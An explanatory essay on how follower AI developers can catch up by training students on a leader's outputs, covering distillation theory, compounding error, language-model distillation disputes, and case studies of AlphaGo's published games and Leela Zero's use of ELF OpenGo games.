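# Catching up by imitating a leader's outputs in Go and language models

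## What it means to learn from another system's outputs

In machine learning, imitation means training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A Go program can learn from the moves of a stronger Go program, and a language model can learn from text that a stronger language model wrote. The student can start learning from these outputs without access to the teacher's weights, the numbers a neural network learns during training, which most leading companies keep secret.

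This makes imitation an obvious route for a developer that has fallen behind. The leader has already paid for the computing time and the failed experiments, and then publishes or sells its system's outputs. Go programmers got such outputs when DeepMind released games that its program AlphaGo had played, and in 2025 and 2026 American AI companies accused Chinese ones of training on their models' answers. Whether a follower can catch up this way depends on what it copies, how much it copies, and what else it uses to build the student.

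### How a Go engine works

A modern Go engine combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of who is winning (the value). The first versions of AlphaGo used separate policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero merged the two into one network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero in full.

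The search looks ahead by playing out continuations in memory. It uses the policy to choose which moves to explore and the value to score the positions it reaches, and it counts how often it tries each move. The counts become a new set of move probabilities, usually much better than the network's first guess. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 such simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

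On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 75% of their games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search. Without search, the same network played whichever move it gave the highest probability and reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Looking ahead therefore added more than 2,000 points, and a student that copies only the moves the network picks without search will miss them unless its developer adds search.

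The network itself came from self-play. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and played against itself, with the search choosing every move. Training then pushed the network's move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π, and its value v towards the actual result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, the quantity to minimise was

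(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

where the sum runs over the moves a. A better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search supplied better targets for the next round. The network was thus already an imitator, with its own search as the teacher. An outsider who obtains the search's choices can do the copying without paying for the games, of which the first three-day run took 4.9 million and a later forty-day run 29 million.

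### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Developers build a language model in stages. Training on a vast amount of general text produces a base model, which has a command of language, much factual knowledge and some ability to reason, but does not reliably respond to a question by answering it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example prompts and answers, with each token of the answer as a target. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own attempts at a task, and the training rewards the successful ones. This feedback is less detailed than SFT's. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines,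 gives the example of a student model that wrongly answers 21 to a sum. RL makes the whole attempt less likely without identifying the step that failed.

Imitation fits most easily into SFT, where a teacher's answers can replace human ones. It is harder to use in RL. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert points out that generating attempts takes most of the computing power in RL, and that the model in training has to generate them itself. A teacher can still help grade them.

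Language models also differ from Go engines in where the student begins. AlphaGo Zero's network started with random weights, while a language model trained to imitate another nearly always starts as a base model that its developer trained or downloaded. Some of the skill it appears to have copied may therefore have already been in the base model.

### What there is to copy

A teacher's output reveals, at a minimum, its choice, meaning the move it played or the answer it gave. A Go board has 361 points, and a game record shows which of them the engine picked, but not whether the second-best move was nearly as good or would have lost the game.

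A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. For a hard problem, adding the trace to the answer can turn one short target into thousands of tokens, each of which the student can learn to predict. The nearest equivalent in Go is the list of variations that an engine examined. OpenAI does not show its models' traces by default. Google showed Gemini's at first but later hid them, which Lambert attributes to fear of copying.

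Full probabilities show the student how the teacher ranks the options it didn't choose. On an empty Go board, the student receives 362 probabilities (one for each of the 361 points and one for a pass) instead of one move. Anyone can get these probabilities from a Go engine or language model whose weights are public. According to Lambert, the paid interfaces (APIs) to closed models do not expose what a student would need.

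The material described so far can all come from the teacher's own games and texts, but the teacher can also judge what the student does. Suppose a student engine makes a move and the teacher's estimate of the student's winning chances drops from 60% to 45%. The student's developer now knows that this move was bad, in a position the student reached by itself. Thinking Machines compares the first kind of learning to watching a chess grandmaster play, and the second to having a coach grade each of your moves.

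This ranking is only approximate, because how much information a judgement contains depends on its form. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a mark evaluates only the answer given, whereas a set of probabilities also covers the alternatives. A bare "wrong" on the student's answer therefore contains less information than the teacher's probabilities on text the teacher wrote. The most informative signal is the teacher's full probabilities at every token of the student's own attempt.

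A follower with access only to a closed model can get some feedback on its own model's outputs. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines teachers that return only text, and uses that text to evaluate what the student currently writes. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher reads the student's responses and returns written diagnoses and corrections. Some of this feedback is much more useful for training than the rest, so the developer still has to work out what to ask for.

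### Strict and loose distillation

These methods are usually called distillation, a term with two meanings. The strict one goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to compress a large network, or the average of several, into a small one that takes less computation to run. They trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, including those of the wrong answers. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. These ratios, which a label alone omits, show how the large network generalises.

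The trouble is that a confident teacher's smaller probabilities lie so close to zero that they hardly affect the training. Hinton and colleagues raise them with a temperature τ. If the network gives option i the raw score zᵢ, its probability becomes

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Take three moves with raw scores 6, 2 and 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%; at τ = 4 they are 63%, 23% and 14%. The order is the same, but the student can now see it. With pᵢ for the teacher's softened probabilities and qᵢ for the student's, both at the same temperature, the distillation loss is

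L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Where the correct answers are known, Hinton and colleagues add a second term for predicting them, usually with a much lower weight. In that case they also multiply the first term by τ², where τ is the temperature, because a higher temperature shrinks that term's effect on the student's parameters. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

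One of their experiments shows how much information the soft probabilities can carry. They removed every 3 from the student's training images of handwritten digits, but the teacher's probabilities for the other digits still indicated how much each one resembled a 3. After they corrected a single number in the student, its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

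The loose meaning covers almost any training on a teacher's outputs. In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, the term usually means prompting one model for outputs and using them as training data for another, as Toner (2026) described in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The student then trains on a single chosen token at each step, and the loss reduces to −log q for that token. This is ordinary SFT on machine-generated text.

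In principle, learning from a teacher's sampled text differs from learning from its full probabilities only in how much data it takes. Thinking Machines notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so enough samples would lead to the same result. But a continuation to which the teacher gives a 1% chance appears about once in a hundred samples, and nobody samples that many times from every prefix of every answer. The full probabilities include that continuation on the first query.

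Strict distillation remains common inside companies, which can read their own models' probabilities. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as examples. Each developer trained several specialist versions of a model and then used them as teachers for a single student. A follower can normally get only the loose kind from a competitor, which controls access to the teacher. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that loose distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot copy an entire model.

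### Compounding error

A record of the teacher's behaviour covers only the situations the teacher encountered, and a weaker student will encounter others. If the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability e at each step, independently of earlier steps, it stays on the teacher's path for T steps with probability (1 − e)^T. For e = 1% and T = 100, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the student leaves the path in nearly two attempts out of three.

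Leaving the teacher's path is not always harmful, since another move or phrase may work as well. In the worst case, the student goes wrong at every step after its first mistake, because nothing in its training resembles the situation it is now in. Over 100 steps at e = 1%, such a student makes about 37 errors on average, although a test on the teacher's own positions would have predicted one.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that if each step costs between 0 and 1, the student's expected total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most T²e. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the student more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil more of the remaining steps. For the lost student above, with e = 0.1%, the expected number of bad steps is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many for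 twice the length. At e = 1% and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is already the highest total cost possible, so it guarantees nothing.

The remedy is to ask the teacher what it would do in the situations the student reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student first trains on the teacher's demonstrations. Then it acts on its own, the teacher labels each state the student reached with the action it would have taken, and the student retrains on both old and new examples. After enough rounds, the training set includes the student's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

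If the student's error rate on these states is e, its extra cost is now at most uTe, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to that cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, e = 1% and T = 100, the new bound is 1, compared with 100 under the old one. The gain disappears if one mistake ruins everything after it, because u can then be as large as T. This can happen in Go, where no teacher can revive a large group of stones that the student has already let die.

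There is evidence that this carries over to language models. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) had small student models write their own summaries, translations and solutions to arithmetic problems, then trained them on the teacher's probabilities for each token of those texts. The students improved about twice as much as they did with standard distillation (2.1 times as much in summarisation, 1.7 in translation and 1.9 in arithmetic). Thinking Machines cites a larger case from Alibaba's Qwen team. A student distilled on fixed examples scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while teacher feedback on the student's own attempts raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. The Qwen figures are the developer's own, though Thinking Machines got a similar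 saving in compute with the same method.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) raises a serious objection to the pessimism about plain copying. It shows that the number of demonstrations a student needs does not have to grow with the square of the task's length. Linear growth is enough if the teacher always makes the same choice in the same state, and the student uses one set of weights throughout, trains with the logarithmic loss (which language models already use) and can represent the teacher exactly. Under those conditions, querying the teacher interactively brings no general advantage. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students did no worse relative to the teacher on longer tasks.

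A small model learning from a very large one probably does not meet the condition that the student can represent the teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers students that fail this condition, and their errors can build up again even in simple problems. Interactive help also has limits. Song and Zheng cite work on mathematical reasoning in which a fixed teacher continued a student's text less accurately as that text grew longer, and other work in which a stronger teacher produced a weaker student.

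An archive of games or answers is less useful to a follower than a system it can query. An open Go engine will evaluate any position the follower reaches, and a commercial language model will comment on any text as long as its owner keeps the follower's account open.

### The share of the gap closed

A student's final score alone says little about imitation, because it includes whatever the student could do before. A fairer measure is

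share of the gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose the teacher scores 80 on a test and the student scores 40. If the student scores 60 after training on the teacher's outputs, it has closed half of the 40-point gap. By this measure, a student that overtakes its teacher closes more than 100% of the gap, and one whose score falls after training closes a negative percentage.

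The same student can close different shares of the gap to its teacher on different tests. In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the teacher was an average of ten networks. It classified 61.1% of short slices of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single network trained in the ordinary way and 60.8% for the distilled network, which therefore closed 86% of the gap. On wrongly transcribed words, the distilled network closed 100% of the gap, with an error rate of 10.7%, the same as the teacher's, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary network. But that gap is only 0.2 percentage points, and the error rates are rounded to one decimal, so the 100% deserves little weight. Hinton and colleagues also mention a similar project by another group, whose best student closed only 28% of the gap in error rate.

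Go provides a stronger reason not to measure agreement in place of strength. Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games and gave each the same search. Merging the policy and value networks made the student slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves but raised its playing strength by around 600 Elo. A more modern network design added over 600 Elo. These differences came entirely from the students, since the teacher's data never changed.

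Equal gains in Elo rating also don't produce equal gains in win rate. A student rated 400 points below its teacher should win about 9% of their games. Closing half of that gap raises the figure to roughly 25%, still well short of the 50% expected in an even match.

The formula also assumes the teacher's score stays fixed, but leaders usually keep improving. If the leader in the invented example releases a new model that scores 95 while the student climbs from 40 to 60, the student has closed half the gap to the old model, but its gap to the leader's best model has only shrunk from 40 points to 35.

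## AlphaGo's published games

Between 2015 and 2017, 216 games by AlphaGo became public. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built the program, added an interactive library of openings at the end of 2017. A rival developer could have used both the games and the library as training data.

### What DeepMind released

The most complete list of these games is *AlphaGo*, a web page hosted by the Dutch research institute CWI. It gives dates and results for most of them. The move totals below are sums of its figures.

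| Games | Date | Number | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Self-play games with commentary | February 2016 | 3 | 648 |
| Match against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 5 | 1,033 |
| Online games as "Magist" and "Master" | December 2016 to January 2017 | 60 | 11,244 |
| Future of Go Summit, including the match against Ke Jie | May 2017 | 5 | 1,127 |
| Self-play games | May 2017 | 50 | 13,404 |
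| Self-play games with video | July 2017 | 5 | 1,301 |
| Games issued with the AlphaGo Zero paper | October 2017 | 83 | not listed |

AlphaGo played 75 of these games with humans. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 and Lee Sedol, one of the most successful players in the world, 4–1. It then won all 60 of its fast online games. At the summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0. It also beat a team of five professionals there and played in a pair game, partnering a professional on each side.

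DeepMind chose to publish the other 141. As the summit closed on 27 May 2017, *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) announced 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself with full-length thinking times. DeepMind planned to post ten a day, though *AlphaGo* dates the last 40 to 28 May. The 83 records published with the AlphaGo Zero paper consist of 20 games against the version that beat Lee Sedol, 20 against Master, 20 self-play games from each of the two training runs, and three fast self-play games from different stages of training.

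These games vary a lot in quality, so a model trained on all of them would be imitating players of very different strengths. DeepMind split each AlphaGo Zero run into 20 periods and had the best network from each period play one game against itself, so the earliest records come from networks that had barely started learning. Silver and colleagues write that after three hours of training, the network played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. The finished versions also differed widely, with ratings of 3,739 for the one that played Lee Sedol, 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero.

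The library of openings, AlphaGo Teach, contained a different kind of output. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) reported its launch on 11 December. For each position, the library showed the moves humans usually play, AlphaGo's preferred move, and AlphaGo's estimate of the chance of winning. In Yicai Global's *DeepMind unveils AlphaGo Teach to inspire players to explore ancient game*, DeepMind mentions 6,000 popular openings, 231,000 human games and the 75 games AlphaGo had played with humans, which agrees with the inventory above.

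The forum thread *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* reproduces an announcement in which Aja Huang of DeepMind gave the technical details. AlphaGo extended every opening by 20 moves, which produced about 20,000 branches and 370,000 positions. It spent nearly ten minutes on each position and ran 10 million simulations, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used 1,600 per move in its training games. At that rate, a single copy of the program would need about seven years to analyze the whole library. DeepMind used the Master version because the timetable for the paper in *Nature* kept it from using a later one.

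### What DeepMind kept

DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in two papers but did not release its code or weights. Hassabis and Silver said they hoped other developers would use the method to build strong Go programs of their own. The AlphaGo Zero paper's data availability statement lists two public collections of human games but none of the program's own games. DeepMind did not release the millions of games from the program's two training runs.

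DeepMind published 50 of AlphaGo's self-play games, a tiny number compared with the program's ordinary output. According to *Power Report (2)* (Power, 2017), AlphaGo could apparently finish a game against itself in about three seconds, or roughly 30,000 a day. At that speed, 50 games would take two and a half minutes, though the published games were played more slowly and were probably better.

The records also omit most of what the program computed while playing, including the search's probabilities for the moves it didn't choose. AlphaGo Teach later showed how AlphaGo rated alternative moves, but only for openings.

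Nobody outside DeepMind could submit a position for analysis. AlphaGo Teach only let users move through stored branches. If a student engine left those branches with an unusual twelfth move, the library had no analysis of the positions that followed. This ruled out the standard remedy for compounding error, which is to ask the teacher about situations the student has reached.

### The volume of data

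The 133 games with listed lengths contain 29,757 moves, an average of 224 per game. If the 83 AlphaGo Zero records average 200 moves, they add 16,600, for a total of about 46,000 positions, each with one move to predict. Humans chose about 7,200 of those moves.

Leela is a free Go engine that was winning tournament medals in 2008, long before AlphaGo. According to the engine's website, *Leela*, its neural network was trained on more than 32 million positions from high-level games. That is about 690 times as many positions as AlphaGo's published games contain, so adding those games would have increased Leela's training data by less than 0.15%.

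Rotating and reflecting the board gives eight versions of every position, but this adds no new situations, and it can be done with Leela's 32 million too. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network has nearly 23 million weights, calculated from the dimensions that Silver and colleagues give, or almost 500 for each published position. A network of that size could memorise all 216 games and still play badly in other positions.

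The shortage is worse for the value network. All positions in a game share one result, so 46,000 positions provide only 216 outcomes. Overfitting to results was a known problem even with large collections of human games. To avoid this in their experiment with human games, Silver and colleagues reduced the weight of the value error to a hundredth of its usual level.

Leela also shows how closely a value network reflects its training games. Its website warns that it overrates White in handicap games, where Black starts with extra stones. In the human games used to train the network, White was the stronger player and won more often. The network therefore learned that White usually wins such games, which does not help it judge a position between equal opponents.

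AlphaGo Teach was a better source than the games. It covered eight times as many positions, and each came with a recommended move and an estimated chance of winning, which is far more precise than the result of one game. Someone could have copied out the whole library and trained on it, but it contained only opening positions, about 1% as many positions as Leela had.

### What a few hundred games can teach

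A small sample of games is most useful for learning openings, because the same early positions recur. Professional players quickly adopted AlphaGo's openings. In the first game at Wuzhen, Ke Jie played an early stone on the 3-3 point, close to the corner, a move that AlphaGo favoured but humans rarely played. After AlphaGo Teach came out, he complained that an opponent had memorised its variations.

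A professional can learn much more from one example than an untrained network can, because the professional already knows how to work out why a move is good. A developer could have taken a network trained on human games and trained it a little further on AlphaGo's, much as a language-model developer fine-tunes a base model. This would probably have changed little besides how the engine played the opening.

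The games are also evidence that a style works. Suppose an engine often plays an early invasion at the 3-3 point, but the human games in its training data suggest this is a mistake. If Master wins with the same invasion against top professionals, the programmer has a reason to trust the engine. Statistics on so few games are less reliable. White won 38 (76%) of the 50 self-play games from May 2017, which suggests that the points White receives for moving second were more than enough at AlphaGo's level, but the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

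The games contain few examples of how to punish bad moves, because AlphaGo rarely made any and its opponents in self-play were just as good. Leela's developer had the same problem with human games. According to the release notes for version 0.10.0 (May 2017), adding games by weaker players to the training data improved many of the engine's blind spots. AlphaGo's self-play games have no weaker players, so an engine trained on them alone would be especially prone to compounding error.

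The middle of the game poses a further difficulty. AlphaGo may have chosen a move because of a long sequence that it examined but neither player went on to play. The student is given only the move. If a small change elsewhere on the board makes the sequence fail, the same move could be a blunder, and a network would need many similar positions to learn the difference.

### Fine Art, DeepZenGo and other engines

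No developer is known to have documented training a Go engine on AlphaGo's published games. Some may have done so, since commercial developers rarely disclosed their training data in full. The available accounts describe other sources.

The best documented is Fine Art, the engine of the Chinese internet company Tencent. It won the main computer Go tournament in March 2017, beating Japan's DeepZenGo in the final. Liu Yongsheng, who led the team, told Synced (2017) that Fine Art had learned from databases of human games and from playing against itself. Its design largely followed the first AlphaGo paper (January 2016), combining a policy network, a value network and a tree search. Liu credited much of its strength to the team's own reinforcement learning methods, including better ways to generate self-play data.

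The dates support him. By 4 March 2016 Tencent had a first demonstration, which played at the level of an intermediate amateur. Fine Art first defeated a professional in August. In November it split two games with Ke Jie and won five of six against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player. By then AlphaGo had played only 13 of the games that are now public, totalling 2,681 moves, which is too few for Fine Art to have reached professional strength by copying them.

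Fine Art's later progress is harder to separate from AlphaGo's influence. By mid-February 2017, it was winning about 90% of its games against national and world champions, and Master had played its 60 games in the meantime. Half of those were on Fox Go, a server that Tencent runs, so the company already had the records. Liu doesn't mention them in the interview. If his team did use the 60 games, they provided only about 11,000 moves, half of them by the losing side. The interview predates the 50 self-play games, so it can't show whether Tencent trained on those.

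Liu also says that top professionals helped the team find Fine Art's mistakes, work out the causes and look for solutions once the program was too strong for ordinary players to test. Fine Art had played 534 games on Fox Go by 9 March 2017 and lost 128 of them. Those losses showed Tencent where its own engine went wrong, which AlphaGo's games could not do.

DeepZenGo is the neural-network version of Zen, a commercial engine by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima. Liu said Zen and the French engine Crazy Stone had both added neural networks in the previous year and become much stronger. Zen's code is closed, and there is no known account of AlphaGo's games being used to train it.

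Some smaller Japanese engines are better documented, because their developers wrote entry statements. The statement for nlp, by 若井 (2018), *AI 竜星戦 2018 参加プログラム「nlp」アピール文*, credits the 2016 AlphaGo paper for the basic design and human games for the training data. The developer of Natsukaze planned to learn from about 720,000 games by another engine, the open Leela Zero, according to *夏風のアピール文書*. That is more than 3,000 times the number of games published from AlphaGo.

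Leela's release notes contain one possible trace of AlphaGo. An opening library from 2016 came from professional games, and the October 2017 version replaced it with a larger, "more modern" one whose source the notes don't identify. The new library may include AlphaGo's games, or games by professionals who had studied them. But an opening library is a list of moves to look up, so adding a game to it is different from training a network on that game.

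AlphaGo was the only program known to have learned from AlphaGo's games in bulk. In a talk that Andy Okun reported from Wuzhen, David Silver, the project's lead researcher, explained that Master's networks had trained on the self-play games of earlier versions. AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best data available. Master's training still started from human games.

### Human games compared with self-play

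The AlphaGo Zero paper includes an experiment that separates skill at predicting moves from skill at playing. Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of the smaller AlphaGo Zero design to predict the human's move in each position of games from KGS, an online Go server. Both copies trained for about three days and used the same kind of search when they played.

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than the self-play network did. On a separate collection of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. On KGS games it wasn't trained on, it matched 60.4% of the moves, a record at the time.

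It also played better at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, the self-play version had also passed the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train.

DeepMind could fit a lot of play into one day because it ran many games at once. Assuming an even pace, the first 24 hours of the run produced about 1.6 million games. One machine playing a single game at a time, with 200 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, would need about four years to play that many. A developer without DeepMind's hardware therefore had good reason to keep using human games.

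The network trained on human games predicted human moves better but played worse than the self-play network, partly because the test counts only the human's move as correct. Suppose professionals almost always play one move in a certain position, but a different move is slightly better. The network trained on human games chooses the usual move and is scored as correct, while the self-play network chooses the better move and is scored as wrong. AlphaGo Zero did come to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had not known. The KGS games were also played by amateurs, so a network had to predict their mistakes to predict the games well.

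The test also gives every move the same weight, although some moves affect the result of a Go game more than others. Two engines can agree with professionals equally often but get very different results if one disagrees in quiet positions where several moves are about equally good and the other disagrees in a fight that decides the game.

Another likely cause is the judgement of who is winning, because the search relies on it to compare the positions it reaches. Silver and colleagues write that the network trained on human games was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but their table of errors shows the opposite. The human-trained network had an error of 0.207 and the self-play network 0.177, where a perfect network would score 0 and one that always guesses 50–50 would score 0.25. If the table is right, the self-play network was better at predicting who would win, though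 worse at predicting a professional's next move.

Strength and agreement with professionals can still rise together, because many moves are good for humans and machines alike. After 40 days of self-play, the larger AlphaGo Zero network was much stronger than the smaller one and matched the professional's move more often, 51.3% of the time compared with 49.0%. That was still three percentage points below the network trained on human games, which it would have beaten easily.

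This result does not show that imitation fails in general, because the teachers in the experiment were human amateurs and AlphaGo would have been a far better player to copy. Silver and colleagues ran a closer test of that case when they compared network designs using the last 2 million games of an AlphaGo Zero run. That archive was more than 9,000 times the size of the published collection, and only DeepMind had it.

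## Go engines trained on other engines' games

On 2 May 2018, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, an engine that reproduced AlphaGo Zero's training method. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) offered the code and trained weights as a free download. DeepMind had published some of AlphaGo's games but kept the program private. With ELF, anyone who owned a graphics card (GPU) could analyze any position or have the engine play as many games against itself as they wanted.

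### ELF OpenGo's strength and its archive of games

Tian and Zitnick reported that ELF had a 198–2 record against Leela Zero, the strongest publicly downloadable engine at the time. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who also wrote Leela, had started Leela Zero in 2017 as another reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, and volunteers donated the computing time. Leela Zero played with its network 158603eb of 25 April 2018 and default settings. Each engine had 50 seconds per move and did not search during the other's turn. The announcement first gave the score as 200–0, but a setup mistake had given Leela Zero less time than Facebook intended. Facebook replayed the series after Leela Zero's team pointed this out.

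Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that ELF won a longer match against the same network 980–18, a lead of about 700 Elo. ELF also won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

Part of ELF's advantage over Leela Zero may have come from its larger network. ELF had 20 blocks (groups of layers stacked in sequence) and 224 filters (the features each layer computes), while Leela Zero had 15 blocks and 192 filters.

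In February 2019, Facebook (2019) released a network retrained from scratch, 1,500 intermediate versions of it, and the 20 million self-play games they had played. Self-play takes by far the most compute in training. Tian and colleagues used 2,000 GPUs for self-play and eight for learning from the games, so a follower who downloads the archive can train with less than 1% of the hardware. At 200 moves per game, the archive contains about 4 billion positions, compared with roughly 46,000 in AlphaGo's published games. An untrained network played the earliest games, so a follower has to choose which games to imitate.

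Even ELF's late games contain mistakes in ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board and the outcome may depend on a stone 30 moves away. Human beginners learn to read ladders quickly, but Tian and colleagues found that ELF learned them slowly and never fully mastered them. A student engine that copies ELF's choices will also copy its ladder mistakes.

### ELF's games in Leela Zero's training

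Leela Zero normally has volunteers' computers play games with the current best network, and the project trains new networks on the most recent games. A new network replaces the current one if it wins about 55% of the games in a test match between them. According to Leela Zero's README, each training record contains the position, the result of the game, and the search's probabilities for every move. AlphaGo's published records left out these probabilities.

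*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) notes that Leela Zero and ELF can run each other's networks. The Leela Zero project could therefore load ELF's network into its own engine and generate ELF games itself, nine months before Facebook published its archive. Wu confirms that Leela Zero used games from stronger ELF networks at various points, and thinks this probably made it learn faster than it would have alone.

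The README describes Leela Zero as a program with no human-provided knowledge and doesn't mention ELF. The description remained true after Leela Zero began training on ELF's games as well as its own, because ELF had also started from random play.

The ELF games seem to have entered the training in the first days of May 2018. On 9 May, a user in the forum thread *LZ's progression* (2018) suspected that ELF was influencing the newest networks. In June, a user in the *Leela Zero progress thread* counted more than 200,000 ELF games and recalled that Pascutto would not let them exceed half of the training window, which held the latest 500,000 games. If all 200,000 were still in the window, they made up 40% of it. The limit is second-hand, but the number of games, which amounts to about 40 million positions, is plausible for a project with hundreds of volunteers.

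Leela Zero began to replace its best network more often, going from once every three or four days between 22 April and 2 May to six times in the following week. The network of 14 May was rated 455 Elo above the one of 18 April, so it should have won 93% of games between them. When one user played the match, the newer network won 78–22, which corresponds to a gain of about 220 Elo.

The discrepancy comes from how Leela Zero selected networks. A new network that is no better than the old one has about a 1 in 39 chance of winning at least 55% of a 400-game match. The project tested many candidates and kept those that reached 55%, so some of the measured improvement at each step was luck, and these lucky gains accumulated in the ratings.

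ELF's original network is a better yardstick because it never changed. The project repeatedly played it against the latest Leela Zero network, and the user Uberdude listed the results in chut's thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* The table combines that list with results from the other two threads. The last column converts each win rate into an Elo lead, to the nearest 5 points.

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero network | Blocks | ELF's win rate | ELF's lead (Elo) |
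|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | about #130 | 15 | 93% | 450 |
| 9 May | #136 | 15 | 94% | 480 |
| 20 May | #141 | 15 | 90% | 380 |
| 3 June | about #147 | 15 | 86% | 320 |
| 29 July | #157 | 15 | 72.5% | 170 |
| 30 July | #159 | 20 | 79.5% | 235 |
| 16 August | #166 | 20 | 74% | 180 |
| 25 August | #172 | 20 | 69.7% | 145 |

Between 4 May and 25 August, Leela Zero closed about two thirds of the gap to the original ELF. Its official rating greatly exaggerated its progress. By 30 July that rating had risen 1,114 points, but the rating of ELF, which had not changed, had also risen 882 points on the same scale, so Uberdude estimated Leela Zero's real gain at about 232 points.

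ELF's games can't account for all of that progress. The burst of new networks in the first week didn't reduce ELF's lead, perhaps by chance or because the new networks had mainly become good at beating their predecessors. Leela Zero had also been improving before ELF and would surely have continued to improve without it.

At about the time the ELF games were added, the project also raised the temperature in self-play to 1, which makes the engine choose moves in proportion to how often the search tried them, instead of always playing the most-tried move. This produces more varied games, and users in the progress thread could not tell whether the faster promotions came from the ELF games, the temperature or both. Nobody ran a second Leela Zero without the ELF games for comparison.

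Network size mattered less in this period. Leela Zero had closed more than 60% of the gap with 15 blocks, and moving to 20 blocks at the end of July made it weaker at first. In June, one forum user had predicted that a 15-block network could never catch a 20-block ELF, and that network #148 would be the last to improve. Network #157 still lost to ELF, but by a much smaller margin. The same user reported in that thread that Pascutto considered a volunteer's 20-block network, trained on the same supply of games, "no stronger" than the current 15-block one.

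A change in Leela Zero's openings may be a sign that it was imitating Facebook's ELF engine. The early 3-3 invasion had been Leela Zero's top opening idea for months. According to 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns*, the invasion dropped to tenth place among its corner patterns in one late-May network and to twelfth in the next. The author did not know whether the training included ELF's games, and did not claim that they had caused the shift.

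If ELF did influence Leela Zero's openings, Leela Zero still did not adopt all of ELF's evaluations. *Learning Elfish* discusses a corner position in which a newer ELF network estimated that a common knight's move lowered the winning chances by seven percentage points. Leela Zero #157 estimated a drop of less than one point. Leela Zero was still training on its own games and their results, which could override what it learned from ELF's games.

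### Did Leela Zero overtake ELF?

Leela Zero came much closer to the version of ELF it had learned from, but Facebook improved ELF in the meantime. In the summer of 2018, an updated ELF beat Leela Zero #160 by 18–2 with equal thinking time, according to a user in the *Leela Zero progress thread*.

A larger network helped. *Learning Elfish* (2018) reports that a volunteer called bjiyxo trained 40-block networks on Leela Zero's games, perhaps with some of ELF's, and that the updated ELF won only 58% of its games against one of them. By February 2019, Leela Zero itself had moved ahead of ELF. In *Elf OpenGo paper released* (2019), a user cites a match in which the updated ELF won 33.5% of its games against Leela Zero #200 when both searched the same number of positions.

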